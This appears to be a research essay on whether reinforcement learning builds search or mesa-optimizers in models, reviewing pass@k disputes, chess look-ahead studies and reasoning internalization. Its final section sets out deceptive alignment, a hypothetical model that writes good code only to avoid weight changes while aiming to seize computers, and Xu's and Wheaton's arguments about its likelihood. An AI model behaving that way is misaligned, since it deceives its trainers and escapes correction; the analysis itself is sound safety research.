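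Some skills may also need more than a trigger. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports a direction in a base model's activations that makes a reasoning model backtrack, or abandon a line of thought and return to an earlier point. The same direction does not make the base model backtrack, so the base model seems to have a relevant concept that isn't yet connected to the behavior. Venhoff and colleagues may have had more success because they optimized their vectors to produce each behavior in the base model.

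### From triggering a skill to comparing outcomes

An agent can trigger a skill without comparing options, so learning to do this does not make it a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense. The agent on the small grid only had to output A and then B. Kobayashi and colleagues' policy faced a single sequence of six pairs, so it could succeed by memorizing their order. Neither experiment required the agent to predict what would happen if it chose differently. Hanna and Corrado describe their model of thinking as one "without any notion of forward prediction and search".

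The skills themselves might still involve search. The same code can send the robot to blue from different positions and past different obstacles, so it works like a goal that one can change while keeping the ability to navigate. Nobody had demonstrated changing the goal this way in the Sokoban network. But the model may only have learned a good direction for each position and goal, and Kobayashi and colleagues did not test whether it compares routes.

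Theorem 5 does not distinguish thought actions that start a search from other thought actions. If a pretrained model can list moves, predict the replies and pick the best move, reward can therefore select the words that start this process. The chess models of Shen and colleagues had learned to write out lines of play before they received any reward. A search of this kind could become dominant after little further training, but only if pretraining or demonstrations had already supplied both the world model and the ability to compare moves.

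One way to tell a search from a trigger is to change what the thoughts contain. Replacing a search's predictions with nonsense should make it work much worse, while a trigger may still work as long as something is there. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) reports such a test on a language model with about 8 billion parameters that can think in vectors instead of words. On problems the model had solved this way, replacing the vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by 66.7 percentage points, but replacing them with random vectors of the same length lowered it by only 9.5. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on what the vectors contained.

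*The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports similar tests on a chess model that also thinks in vectors, and finds no evidence that the model relied on the vectors' content before or after reinforcement learning. Looking ahead helps in chess, so one might have expected reward to produce a search here. Written reasoning could well do better on such a test, since the partial sums in the addition problems helped by leaving only one addition to do.

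## Whether reinforcement learning builds new procedures or strengthens old ones

If reinforcement learning only makes existing procedures more frequent, it can strengthen a search that the pretrained model already performs occasionally, but not create one. If it can also combine separate skills into a procedure the model has never carried out, a good world model and a few planning habits may be enough for it to build a search. In 2025, researchers who compared language models before and after reinforcement learning disagreed about which is true. In 2026, others ran the comparison on models whose earlier training they controlled, and their results explain much of the disagreement.

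### The dispute over pass@k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained further on rewards for correct answers. The models were given up to 1,024 attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, for example, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved around 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

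They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems and tested it along the way. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
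| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Reinforcement learning made the model far more reliable but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. Of about 50 programming problems, the trained version solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning methods of the time stayed within the limits of the base model. A model trained instead on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts, so learning from another model could extend those limits.

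*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that more problems went from solved to unsolved than from unsolved to solved. But *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion after much longer training. It reports that the trained model always solved some tasks that the base model never solved.

Training length may explain part of the conflict. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), early training mostly exploits strategies that already work, which can narrow the range of solvable problems, while prolonged training explores more and can widen it. If so, the training in the table may have stopped too soon, at 450 steps. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would let the trained model overtake its base model.

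### What pass@k can and cannot show

A solution that appears on average once in 10,000 attempts has a 2.5% chance of appearing in 256 attempts and a 10% chance of appearing in 1,024. The base model's failures in *ProRL* therefore show that solutions were rare, but don't rule out that the model had a small chance of finding them.

A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in one sense every solution already exists in the base model's distribution, and it is trivially true that reinforcement learning only strengthens what is there. (In practice, developers often exclude the least likely tokens when sampling, as Yue and colleagues did, which makes some texts impossible.) It is more useful to ask whether the base model produced the whole solution often enough for training to find it, or produced only the parts.

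A high pass@k can also overstate what a model can do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of answering a problem correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them, at least one solution used sound reasoning. This makes luck an unlikely explanation for the main result.

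An average can also hide opposite changes. If training makes ten problems unsolvable and five others solvable, pass@k falls despite the five gains. Wu and colleagues avoid this by counting gains and losses separately.

Since pass@k scores only answers, researchers also have to examine the steps to find out whether a procedure has changed.

### Backtracking before any reward

Some of the steps a search needs appear before reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues show the base model Qwen2.5-7B solving a problem about how many residents of a town own four kinds of object. The model calculated a negative number of residents, noted that this was impossible and started again. Its second attempt led to a false equation, and its third gave the right answer. The researchers picked this example by hand from 2,048 samples, so it is evidence that the behavior exists but not of how common it is.

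*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested how much four such habits matter: verifying results, backtracking, setting subgoals and reasoning backward from the goal. According to Qu, models that initially lacked these habits improved less under the same reinforcement learning. Training models beforehand on text rich in these habits, including through further pretraining, substantially increased the later gains.

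The habits are therefore very helpful but not strictly necessary, since models without them still improved somewhat. Verification and backtracking also resemble parts of the definition of search, since verification evaluates a candidate and backtracking abandons it for an alternative. If a model already does both sometimes, reward can strengthen them together whenever they lead to a right answer.

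### New shortcuts in an artificial grammar

It is hard to tell whether a model trained on natural language has learned a new procedure, because nobody knows everything in its pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by using an artificial grammar of 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one to three longer strings, and each of these strings contracts back into exactly one letter. For example, if b expands into dff, then dff contracts into b. They pretrained a transformer from scratch on random chains of these single steps.

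They then gave the model strings made by expanding one letter several times, and rewarded it for contracting each string back to that letter. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so the model could take an invalid step without penalty. The model could write at most 256 tokens. At the easiest of five levels, a solution written one step at a time fit within this limit. Each harder level required one more step, so the model needed a shorter way to the answer.

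The pretrained model had 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per difficulty level. It solved 10 problems at the easiest level, 3 at the second, 1 at the third and none at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues checked each step of the trained model's solutions against the grammar and found two kinds of shortcut that were absent from the pretraining data. The first, which they call a macro, combines successive contractions into one step. For example, if ae contracts into c and bc into a, the string bae becomes a in two steps, but the model had learned to write the result directly. The second shortcut contracts two separate parts of a string at once. Macros started to spread after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered single steps. By the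 end of training, most of the macros in the model's solutions were ones it had used before, so it had acquired a stock of reusable shortcuts.

The two hardest levels never occurred in training, so the model learned its shortcuts on easier problems, where it sometimes succeeded. It then used them to solve problems that it had almost no chance of solving at the start. Success in the puzzle world had carried over between rules in a similar way.

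Failures also contributed. The researchers trained another copy only to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first and then stalled, and it produced many more invalid steps. Suppose a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem contains $n$ successes, and that a certain kind of step occurs in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. GRPO then strengthens or weakens the step according to the sign of

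$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

If one attempt in four succeeds and all four contain the same invalid step, the step is equally common in successful and failed attempts. The difference is $1 - 1 = 0$, so GRPO gives the step no net reinforcement. The imitating copy is trained only on the successful attempt, so it learns the invalid step along with the rest.

The pretraining data made a large difference. Shortcuts appeared earlier and in greater numbers when the pretraining chains often contained several contractions in a row. In a control, contractions were as frequent overall as in one of the successful versions but followed one another less often, and reinforcement learning produced few shortcuts. The model therefore needed pretraining examples of the rules applied in sequence, in addition to learning each rule.

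The same thing happened when Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, had to simplify logical circuits. Abdulsalam and colleagues replaced the names of the logical operations with meaningless tokens and taught the model to remove one operation at a time. With a limit of 128 tokens, it rarely solved the circuits that needed a shortcut, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per circuit. Each of these solutions contained at least one valid macro.

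The operations the model learned through reinforcement learning worked whatever the variables were called, but only within one family of simplifications. The model correctly used the two macros required in training on all 42 test circuits where they applied. It also used a closely related macro, which training had never required, on 7 of the 9 circuits where it applied. It never used a macro with a different logical structure, although 11 circuits allowed it.

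### Choosing among methods the model already has

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found large gains without any new method. They used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, which wraps around after 10, and renamed the numbers so that the model could not rely on familiar sums. In evaluation problems, the model had to apply a series of operations to a known number. In inversion problems, it received the result and had to find the starting number.

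A model can solve both kinds of problem forward, by following the operations in order, or backward, by undoing them from the end. Working forward is easier for evaluation, while working backward is easier for inversion. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct one method or both from worked examples with two to five operations. They then applied reinforcement learning either to problems of the same length or to problems with six to nine operations. The table gives the percentage of the longer problems that each model solved in a single attempt.

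| Method in the examples | Before reinforcement learning | After training on short problems | After training on long problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Forward only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

The model that could use both methods at first used one at random. Within about 40 steps of reinforcement learning, it used the forward method for evaluation and the backward method for inversion. The choice works like the thought actions discussed earlier, because the first lines of a solution commit the model to one method.

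Reinforcement learning on long problems changed which method a model used and made existing methods more reliable, but it did not produce a new one. The model that had only the backward method improved from 38.9% to 96.0% on long inversion problems. It stayed at about 12% on evaluation problems because it never developed the forward method, even though that method only requires carrying out the operations in the order given.

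### When separate skills combine

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also trained models on chains of three to five small problems, where each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to these chains if the worked examples had included chains of two, but brought no improvement if they had included only single problems, even though the model could solve each problem on its own.

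They note that this is in tension with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a language model individual functions, withheld their combinations, and found that reinforcement learning taught the model to combine them. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that such a model may have learned a good deal about combining operations from its pretraining text. The length of training may also matter. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for 500 to 1,000 steps, whereas macros took about 5,000 iterations to start spreading in the grammar. The models and tasks are too different to compare these numbers directly, but a short run that finds no new procedure is weak evidence that a longer one wouldn't.

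Qu's experiment with two operations on five-digit strings shows more directly that a model's earlier success on the problems predicts whether reinforcement learning will improve it. The experiment used three small models, each with six different histories of training on the operations and their combinations, which gave 18 starting points. Nine of the 18 had solved at least one test problem before reinforcement learning, and all nine improved. Of the other nine, only the Gemma model described earlier improved, and it had occasionally solved training problems.

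Mastery of the separate operations predicted much less. Some models were trained on the second operation only within 300 examples of combined operations. They failed almost every isolated test of that operation, yet solved 0.1 to 0.5% of the combined problems before reinforcement learning and 17 to 40% afterwards. These models had evidently learned the operation in a form that the isolated test did not trigger. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not establish that testing the operations separately adds anything to counting fully solved problems.

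The same training could look like strengthening or expansion, depending on where the model started. One model went from solving 19% of problems on a single attempt to 87%, and from 53% to 97% within 64 attempts, so reinforcement learning widened the range of problems it could solve in practice. Another already solved 99% within 64 attempts before training, so it had almost nothing to gain except reliability. Qu argues that it makes little sense to ask whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities without saying what the base model could already do, and this seems right.

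When a model's own attempts include no complete successes, a teacher can provide them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find problems near or beyond the limit of a model's ability, adds teacher guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The new reasoning patterns came from the teacher, and reinforcement learning made the models use them reliably.

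### What reward changed in chess

The chess models of Shen and colleagues are closer to the planning that matters for mesa-optimization. They also allow a finer comparison, because each position has a limited number of legal moves and the researchers measured the probability of every one before and after reinforcement learning.

If reward only sharpened existing preferences, the new probability of each move $a$ in a position $s$ would be its old probability raised to some fixed power and rescaled:

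$$\pi_{\text{after}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{before}}(a \mid s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

On a logarithmic scale, sharpening appears as a straight line. The best-fitting line explained 68% of the variation after 50 training steps but only 56% after 750. Training sharpened preferences on average but also increasingly reordered them.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. In one of the hardest positions, the pretrained model gave a wrong move about 95% probability and the right move almost none. Reinforcement learning made the right move its first choice, though another wrong move also had substantial probability.

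Reinforcement learning also strengthened wrong moves more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones. This helps explain the pass@k dispute, since new successes and new failures largely cancel out when a model has many attempts. For the larger chess models, pass@16 hardly changed during reinforcement learning while pass@1 kept rising.

The 5% threshold is generous, however. Shen and colleagues sampled eight attempts per puzzle, and a move with a probability of 4% turns up at least once in eight attempts 28% of the time. Ordinary strengthening could probably have promoted many of these moves easily.

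### Small changes to the weights

Reinforcement learning can achieve these effects with a very simple change to the network. Morris and colleagues trained only 13 parameters, but training that can change every weight also ends up making a simple change. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (ICLR 2026), Cai and colleagues kept only a rank-1 part of the weight change and recovered over 99% of the gain in reasoning.

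A weight matrix $W$ turns incoming activations $h$ into $Wh$. A rank-1 change consists of one input direction $v$, one output direction $u$ and a strength $\sigma$, and it gives

$$(W + \sigma u v^\top)h = Wh + \sigma\,(v \cdot h)\,u$$

The changed matrix measures how far its input points along $v$ and adds a proportional amount of $u$ to its normal output. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, such a change takes about 8,200 numbers to describe, compared with 16.8 million for an arbitrary one.

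Adding $u$ can have an effect much larger than the change itself, because the rest of the network responds to it. If later layers already respond to that direction by checking the last result, adding $u$ starts the whole check, however complicated it is. The softmax can magnify the effect further. If a token has a probability of 0.1%, raising its logit by 7 increases that to about 52%. If the token is "Wait", the model may then try the problem again.

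Each step a model generates becomes input for the next, so small differences in accuracy accumulate. If each step of a 500-step solution is right 99% of the time, the whole solution is right 0.7% of the time. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99.9% raises that figure to 61%, so a slight improvement in each step can look like a new ability.

The rank-1 result makes it unlikely that the gains came from large amounts of new knowledge, but it doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning built a new procedure. A small change may be enough to join two existing operations so that together they can do something neither could do alone. Because the result measures performance on reasoning problems, it also provides little evidence about changes that leave the answers the same, such as a change in the model's goal.

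### Whether any of these procedures is search

In the controlled experiments, reinforcement learning produced new procedures when the model could already perform the individual operations in some form, had some experience of using them together, and occasionally succeeded on some training problems. It then selected the combinations that worked, compressed them and made them reliable. For search, this means the model has to propose actions, predict their results and judge those results together in at least some rollouts.

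The shortcuts in the grammar and the circuits are closer to the opposite of search. A macro replaces several steps with a single step that the model writes directly, so it is a small piece of an amortized policy. The token limit pushed training toward these shortcuts by making long solutions impossible. With a generous limit and harder problems, the same process might favor longer comparisons, but these experiments didn't test that. In the arithmetic experiment, the model could choose the right method by recognizing the type of problem, without predicting how either method would turn out.

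The chess models come closest. Shen and colleagues made worked examples by having a pretrained model propose eight first moves and continue each in several ways, including the opponent's replies. They wrote out these lines of play, and the chess program Stockfish picked the best one as the answer. After reinforcement learning, the models predicted better replies and more often played the best of the moves they had considered. They also went back to earlier lines more often, although the examples listed the lines in strict order. Going back could be a new way of searching or just a looser use of the format.

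One test suggests that the content of these lines matters. When Shen and colleagues replaced the opponent's predicted replies with the real ones from the puzzle and let the model continue, it solved more puzzles on a single attempt. A model that used its written lines only as a trigger should not have benefited. However, the real replies may have given away part of the solution, and the models tested had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

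These models therefore generate options, predict consequences and choose, which meets most of the definition of search. How they evaluate the options is least clear, because the text contains no scores. They may rank lines by how likely they are to win, by their resemblance to Stockfish's choices, or by features typical of puzzle solutions. All three criteria would earn nearly the same reward, so the experiment cannot identify a mesa-objective or even establish that the models represent one.

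The models had also learned this written form from examples before receiving any reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether reward could have produced it. One could test this by applying reinforcement learning to chess models trained only on games, letting them write any moves before playing, and checking whether they begin to compare lines of play.

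## When a pretrained model has no need of search

A chess model trained only on games might never start comparing lines of play, because it may already choose good moves without doing so. Game records contain the moves players chose after thinking, and published proofs omit most failed attempts. A model trained to predict such data learns the results of planning and can produce similar results without planning. Reinforcement learning then only has to make this amortized policy more reliable. In the adapted budget formula, this is the case where the prior competence $b$ is so large that search adds nothing.

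The argument works only if good habits carry over to situations outside the training data. Chess is a demanding test of this, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before.

### Strong chess without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates of Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through future moves. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each legal move in each position from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess. It produced 15.3 billion estimates at 50 milliseconds each, which used about 24 years of computing time. During play, a simple program runs the transformer once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

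In 2024 the network reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. In a tournament among programs, it reached only 2299, while Stockfish, with the time limit it had as the network's teacher, reached 2711. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should score about $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ points per game, so Stockfish would score about 91% against the network.

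The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, nearly as many as AlphaZero did with a tree search. Memorization cannot explain this strength, because only 1.3% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training. But "without search" needs two qualifications. Trying every legal move and picking the best is a search one step deep. The network also gave all forced wins the same value, so it sometimes switched between winning plans instead of finishing one. When its top five moves all looked almost certain to win, the researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among them.

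Later work removes both qualifications. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained a network with 191 million parameters on games by Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine that learns by playing against itself with a tree search. The network reached a rating of 2466 when it evaluated every legal move, and 2374 when it output a move directly from a single run. The direct version was stronger than the network of Ruoss and colleagues and used less than 2% as much computation per move.

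Adding a tree search still makes chess networks considerably stronger. In the table, the figures for AlphaZero and Leela come from Ruoss and colleagues, those for the low-budget network from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), and those for ChessLFM from *CHSM8* (2026). The rating scales differ, so ratings can be compared only within a row or between the first two rows.

| Network | Search per move | Rating without search | Rating with search |
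|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2292 | 2858 |
| Low-budget self-play network | 100,000 searches | 1658 | 3251 |
| ChessLFM | About 30 times the usual time | 1687 | 2001 |

A better amortized policy can sometimes make up for a lack of search. Two of the networks in *CHSM8*, neither of which searches, beat ChessLFM with search by 50 to 70 points in direct games, but did worse than it against Stockfish.

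Reward seems to add little to a chess policy that is already this good. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a searchless network through self-play. The run with the best puzzle results raised accuracy by about one percentage point, to 94.9%, but did not measurably raise the network's rating. Runs that kept the policy close to the original did slightly better, improving puzzle accuracy without losing playing strength. This is roughly what one would expect if reward only refined what the network had already learned.

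### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network can search internally even when it runs without a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined a 109-million-parameter network from the chess engine Leela as it played without its usual tree search. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. They count each side's moves separately, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

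The researchers replaced the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this at the third move's destination reduced the odds of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. The largest effect at any other square, excluding the first move's destination and the square where the position was altered, was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%. The researchers also found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, that often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first's. Cutting this connection had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a network with random weights.

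This is strong evidence that the network uses future moves to choose the present one, at least in hard tactical positions. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it had considered both.

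*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) found that a newer Leela network processes its candidate moves largely in parallel. For the two most likely moves in a position, the sets of features that mattered most overlapped by only 7% on average. In one position, the network gave a checkmate in one move a probability of 29%, less than the 36% it gave another move. Removing one of the network's own pawns, which had no bearing on the checkmate, raised the checkmate's probability to 92%. A search that checked what each move led to would have chosen the checkmate with or without the pawn.

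Look-ahead can also find the right move without determining which move the network plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move that the network studied by Jenner and colleagues would have played after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move and the final output did not. The network still showed signs of look-ahead, but its last layers shifted toward safer moves, and most of the solutions it dropped involved a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from safer moves, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In 97% of them, the network's estimate of its chance of winning was higher after the right move than after the one it chose.

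The network therefore looks ahead and probably considers alternatives, but learned habits can outweigh a line it has already found and would rate as better. It only partly fits the strict definition of a mesa-optimizer.

Leela's network learned from the results of tree search by an earlier network, much as the network of Ruoss and colleagues learned from Stockfish. Learning to predict what a search would choose in new positions apparently taught Leela's network part of the search. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the same may have happened in the network of Ruoss and colleagues, which is similar in design and strength. Imitating planners can thus make it unnecessary for reinforcement learning to build search, because the model may act well without searching or may already have learned part of the search.

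### Training the reasoning away

If written reasoning only helps a model reach an answer that its weights could produce directly, further training should be able to remove the reasoning. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) defines internalization as changing a network's weights so that it carries out a many-step procedure in far fewer steps. One of the paper's examples is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned to imitate its own tree search.

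Their main experiments used simpler tasks, such as keeping a running total that wraps around after reaching a fixed number. For totals that wrap around at 7, there are more than $10^{21}$ possible sequences of 25 inputs, so a network cannot store the answers. Transformers failed when trained to give only the final total but succeeded when trained to write every intermediate total. The researchers then removed the intermediate totals from the training data a few at a time. This often produced a network that gave the right final total immediately, sometimes with only one layer.

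The researchers tested the networks on unfamiliar sequences, drawn in a different way so that their sums were unusually distributed. Networks that wrote out every step did almost as well as before, but networks that had internalized the steps were much less likely to succeed. In the examples shown, their accuracy on these sequences fell as they internalized more steps. At a fixed number of parameters, wide networks internalized the task better than deep ones, so the networks probably learned a parallel shortcut rather than running the old steps layer by layer. This loss of accuracy may be avoidable, since Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that a simplified transformer can internalize a related task exactly, for every input.

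Mathematical reasoning shows a similar pattern. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write solutions either unaided or with a correct solution provided. They then trained copies of the model, each on 800 correct solutions of one kind. The table gives accuracy in percent on the 2024 AIME and on MATH500, an easier benchmark.

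| Further training | Length of the solutions | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 54.8 | 92.2 |
| Unaided solutions | About 12,000 tokens | 51.0 | 90.9 |
| Solutions written with a correct one in view | About 2,000 tokens | 20.2 | 65.5 |

The two sets differ in content as well as length. A model that can see the solution has no reason to doubt a step or try another, so its text leaves out behavior that an unaided model needs. Kim and colleagues therefore ran ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty on ten words that express uncertainty, such as "wait" and "perhaps". Reasoning became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than when a teacher that could see the solution guided the training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, that training on reasoning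 written toward a known answer lowered accuracy, by up to about 27 percentage points on the hardest competition problems.

How much a model loses depends on how varied the training problems are. When Kim and colleagues trained a model with such a teacher on 128 problems or fewer, it soon did well on them with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, further shortening began to hurt even the training score. The method lowered the model's scores on new competition problems at every training-set size, and most with the fewest training problems. With ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model reasoned at greater length and did better on new problems as the number of training problems grew.

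Compression can also be partial. In *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding* (2026), researchers trained a model on written reasoning and applied the resulting weight changes at different strengths. At one strength, the model answered with little visible reasoning, and at twice that strength, it wrote out its reasoning and used 12.4 times as many tokens. The researchers argue that the model still does the computation internally at the lower strength.

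### Where search should still pay

An unfamiliar situation is the most obvious condition under which a pretrained model would need search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tests a network with 270 million parameters, trained to output Stockfish's best move. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network finished third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting position. It came last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king and Black has to capture everything, against weakened versions of an engine built for chess variants. It still played legal moves about 96% of the time in Horde, so it had retained the rules better than the strategy.

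On Lichess, however, the network's rating was about the same in Chess960 as in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on memorized patterns, which stop working when the pieces start on different squares. An amortized policy may therefore be good enough in unfamiliar situations if its competitors do not search either.

Long chains of dependent steps matter because the number of possible problems grows exponentially with the length of the chain, while the number of kinds of step may stay small. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) models a network that has learned single steps and applies them repeatedly to a problem whose full solution it has never seen. But a long chain alone favors computation at run time, which need not be search. The running total, for example, takes 25 steps and offers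 no choices. Search has an advantage if each step also has several plausible options whose differences show only later.

The improvement from search also has to justify the extra computing time. For the low-budget self-play network in the earlier table, increasing the number of searches from 10,000 to 100,000 added 137 rating points, much less than the earlier increases. With that advantage, the engine's expected score is about 69% against the same engine with a tenth of the searches. This may be enough to decide a championship, but may not justify the extra time in a casual game. Once a direct policy performs as well without thinking, thinking only adds delay, as in Hanna and Corrado's model.

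The last condition is a target beyond what the training data show. A model trained by imitation can somewhat outperform its individual teachers, because it averages out their separate mistakes, but Ruoss and colleagues did not expect their method to do much better than Stockfish. Leela's training gets past this limit by repeating a cycle. A tree search finds better moves than the network would alone, the network learns to predict them, and the improved network then guides a stronger search. Search therefore remains useful even as the network learns to make moves that once required it. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning could work the same way, with models searching on problems at the edge of their abilities and directly answering problems that were once at that edge.

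The tasks on which language models benefit from long reasoning fit these conditions fairly well. Competition mathematics problems are unfamiliar, take many steps and invite many plausible wrong approaches, and accuracy on them fell sharply when training shortened the reasoning. Kim and colleagues examined 2,400 chemistry questions of only six types, and there training that shortened the reasoning improved the results. Much routine work is probably more like the chemistry questions than the mathematics, so a model could handle most of its tasks by habit and still search on the difficult ones.

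### Testing by limiting computation

Limiting a model's run-time computation and measuring where performance falls can test how much the model depends on search. If the policy is amortized, a tight limit should make little difference on familiar problems. If the model searches, performance should fall steadily as the limit tightens, and most on problems where the obvious first choice is wrong. If the text the model writes only triggers a skill, a few words should preserve nearly all of the benefit.

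The simplest way to test whether a model needs its written reasoning is to cut the text short and make the model answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which this often left the answer unchanged, especially in larger models. On easy problems, probes could also detect the answer well before the visible reasoning ended, which suggests that much of the text on such problems is unnecessary.

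Inside a network, the corresponding limit is the number of layers. When Sandmann and colleagues switched off the last layer of Leela's network, its rating fell from 2268 to 1670, and without the last four layers it was 1082. But the network had never learned to play without those layers, so the drop may overstate how much computation good play requires. Ruoss and colleagues trained separate small networks of different depths with the same number of parameters. The networks solved 54.7% of puzzles with 2 layers, 79.5% with 8, and only slightly more, 81.3%, with 16. A fair test should therefore let the model adapt to each limit through training, as Tsilivis and colleagues did by removing steps gradually, and then compare its performance on familiar and unfamiliar problems.

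Even then, a drop shows only that the model needs the computation. The running total becomes unreliable without the steps, although computing it never involved comparing options. To isolate search, one could keep the solution length fixed and vary the number of plausible wrong turns. A model that searches should need more computation as the number of wrong turns grows, while one that follows a known procedure should need about the same amount.

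## Two arguments about the objective: does prior knowledge favor deception or alignment?

Where search does improve a model's performance, a lot depends on the objective of the search. The most worrying possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its trainers want until it can safely pursue a different objective. Suppose a model is being trained to write code, but its objective is to gain control of as many computers as it can. It writes good code because bad ratings would change its weights and therefore its objective. Its ratings look the same as those of a model whose only objective is to write good code.

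A deceptively aligned model has to know a lot about the world and its own training, and pretraining supplies much of that knowledge. Mark Xu argues in *Pre-Training + Fine-Tuning Favors Deception* that this makes deceptive alignment more likely. David Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that pretraining makes it less likely, because pretraining also teaches the model what its trainers want.

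### Xu's argument: the model adapts faster than its weights

Xu starts with three kinds of model that do well on a training objective. An internally aligned model has that objective as its final goal. A corrigibly aligned model's final goal is to satisfy the training objective through a pointer to how its world model represents that objective. A deceptively aligned model pursues the training objective only as a means to a different final goal.

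The argument assumes that pretraining has produced a capable optimizer that tries to do well at the pretraining task. Fine-tuning then rewards a different task. Gradient descent can change the model's final goal, or the model can work out what now earns reward and do it to serve the goal it already has. Xu thinks the second is likely to happen first, because a capable model can work out the new objective as it runs, while gradient descent has to rewrite the goal through many small changes. Once the model behaves well to serve its original goal, gradient descent has little left to correct.

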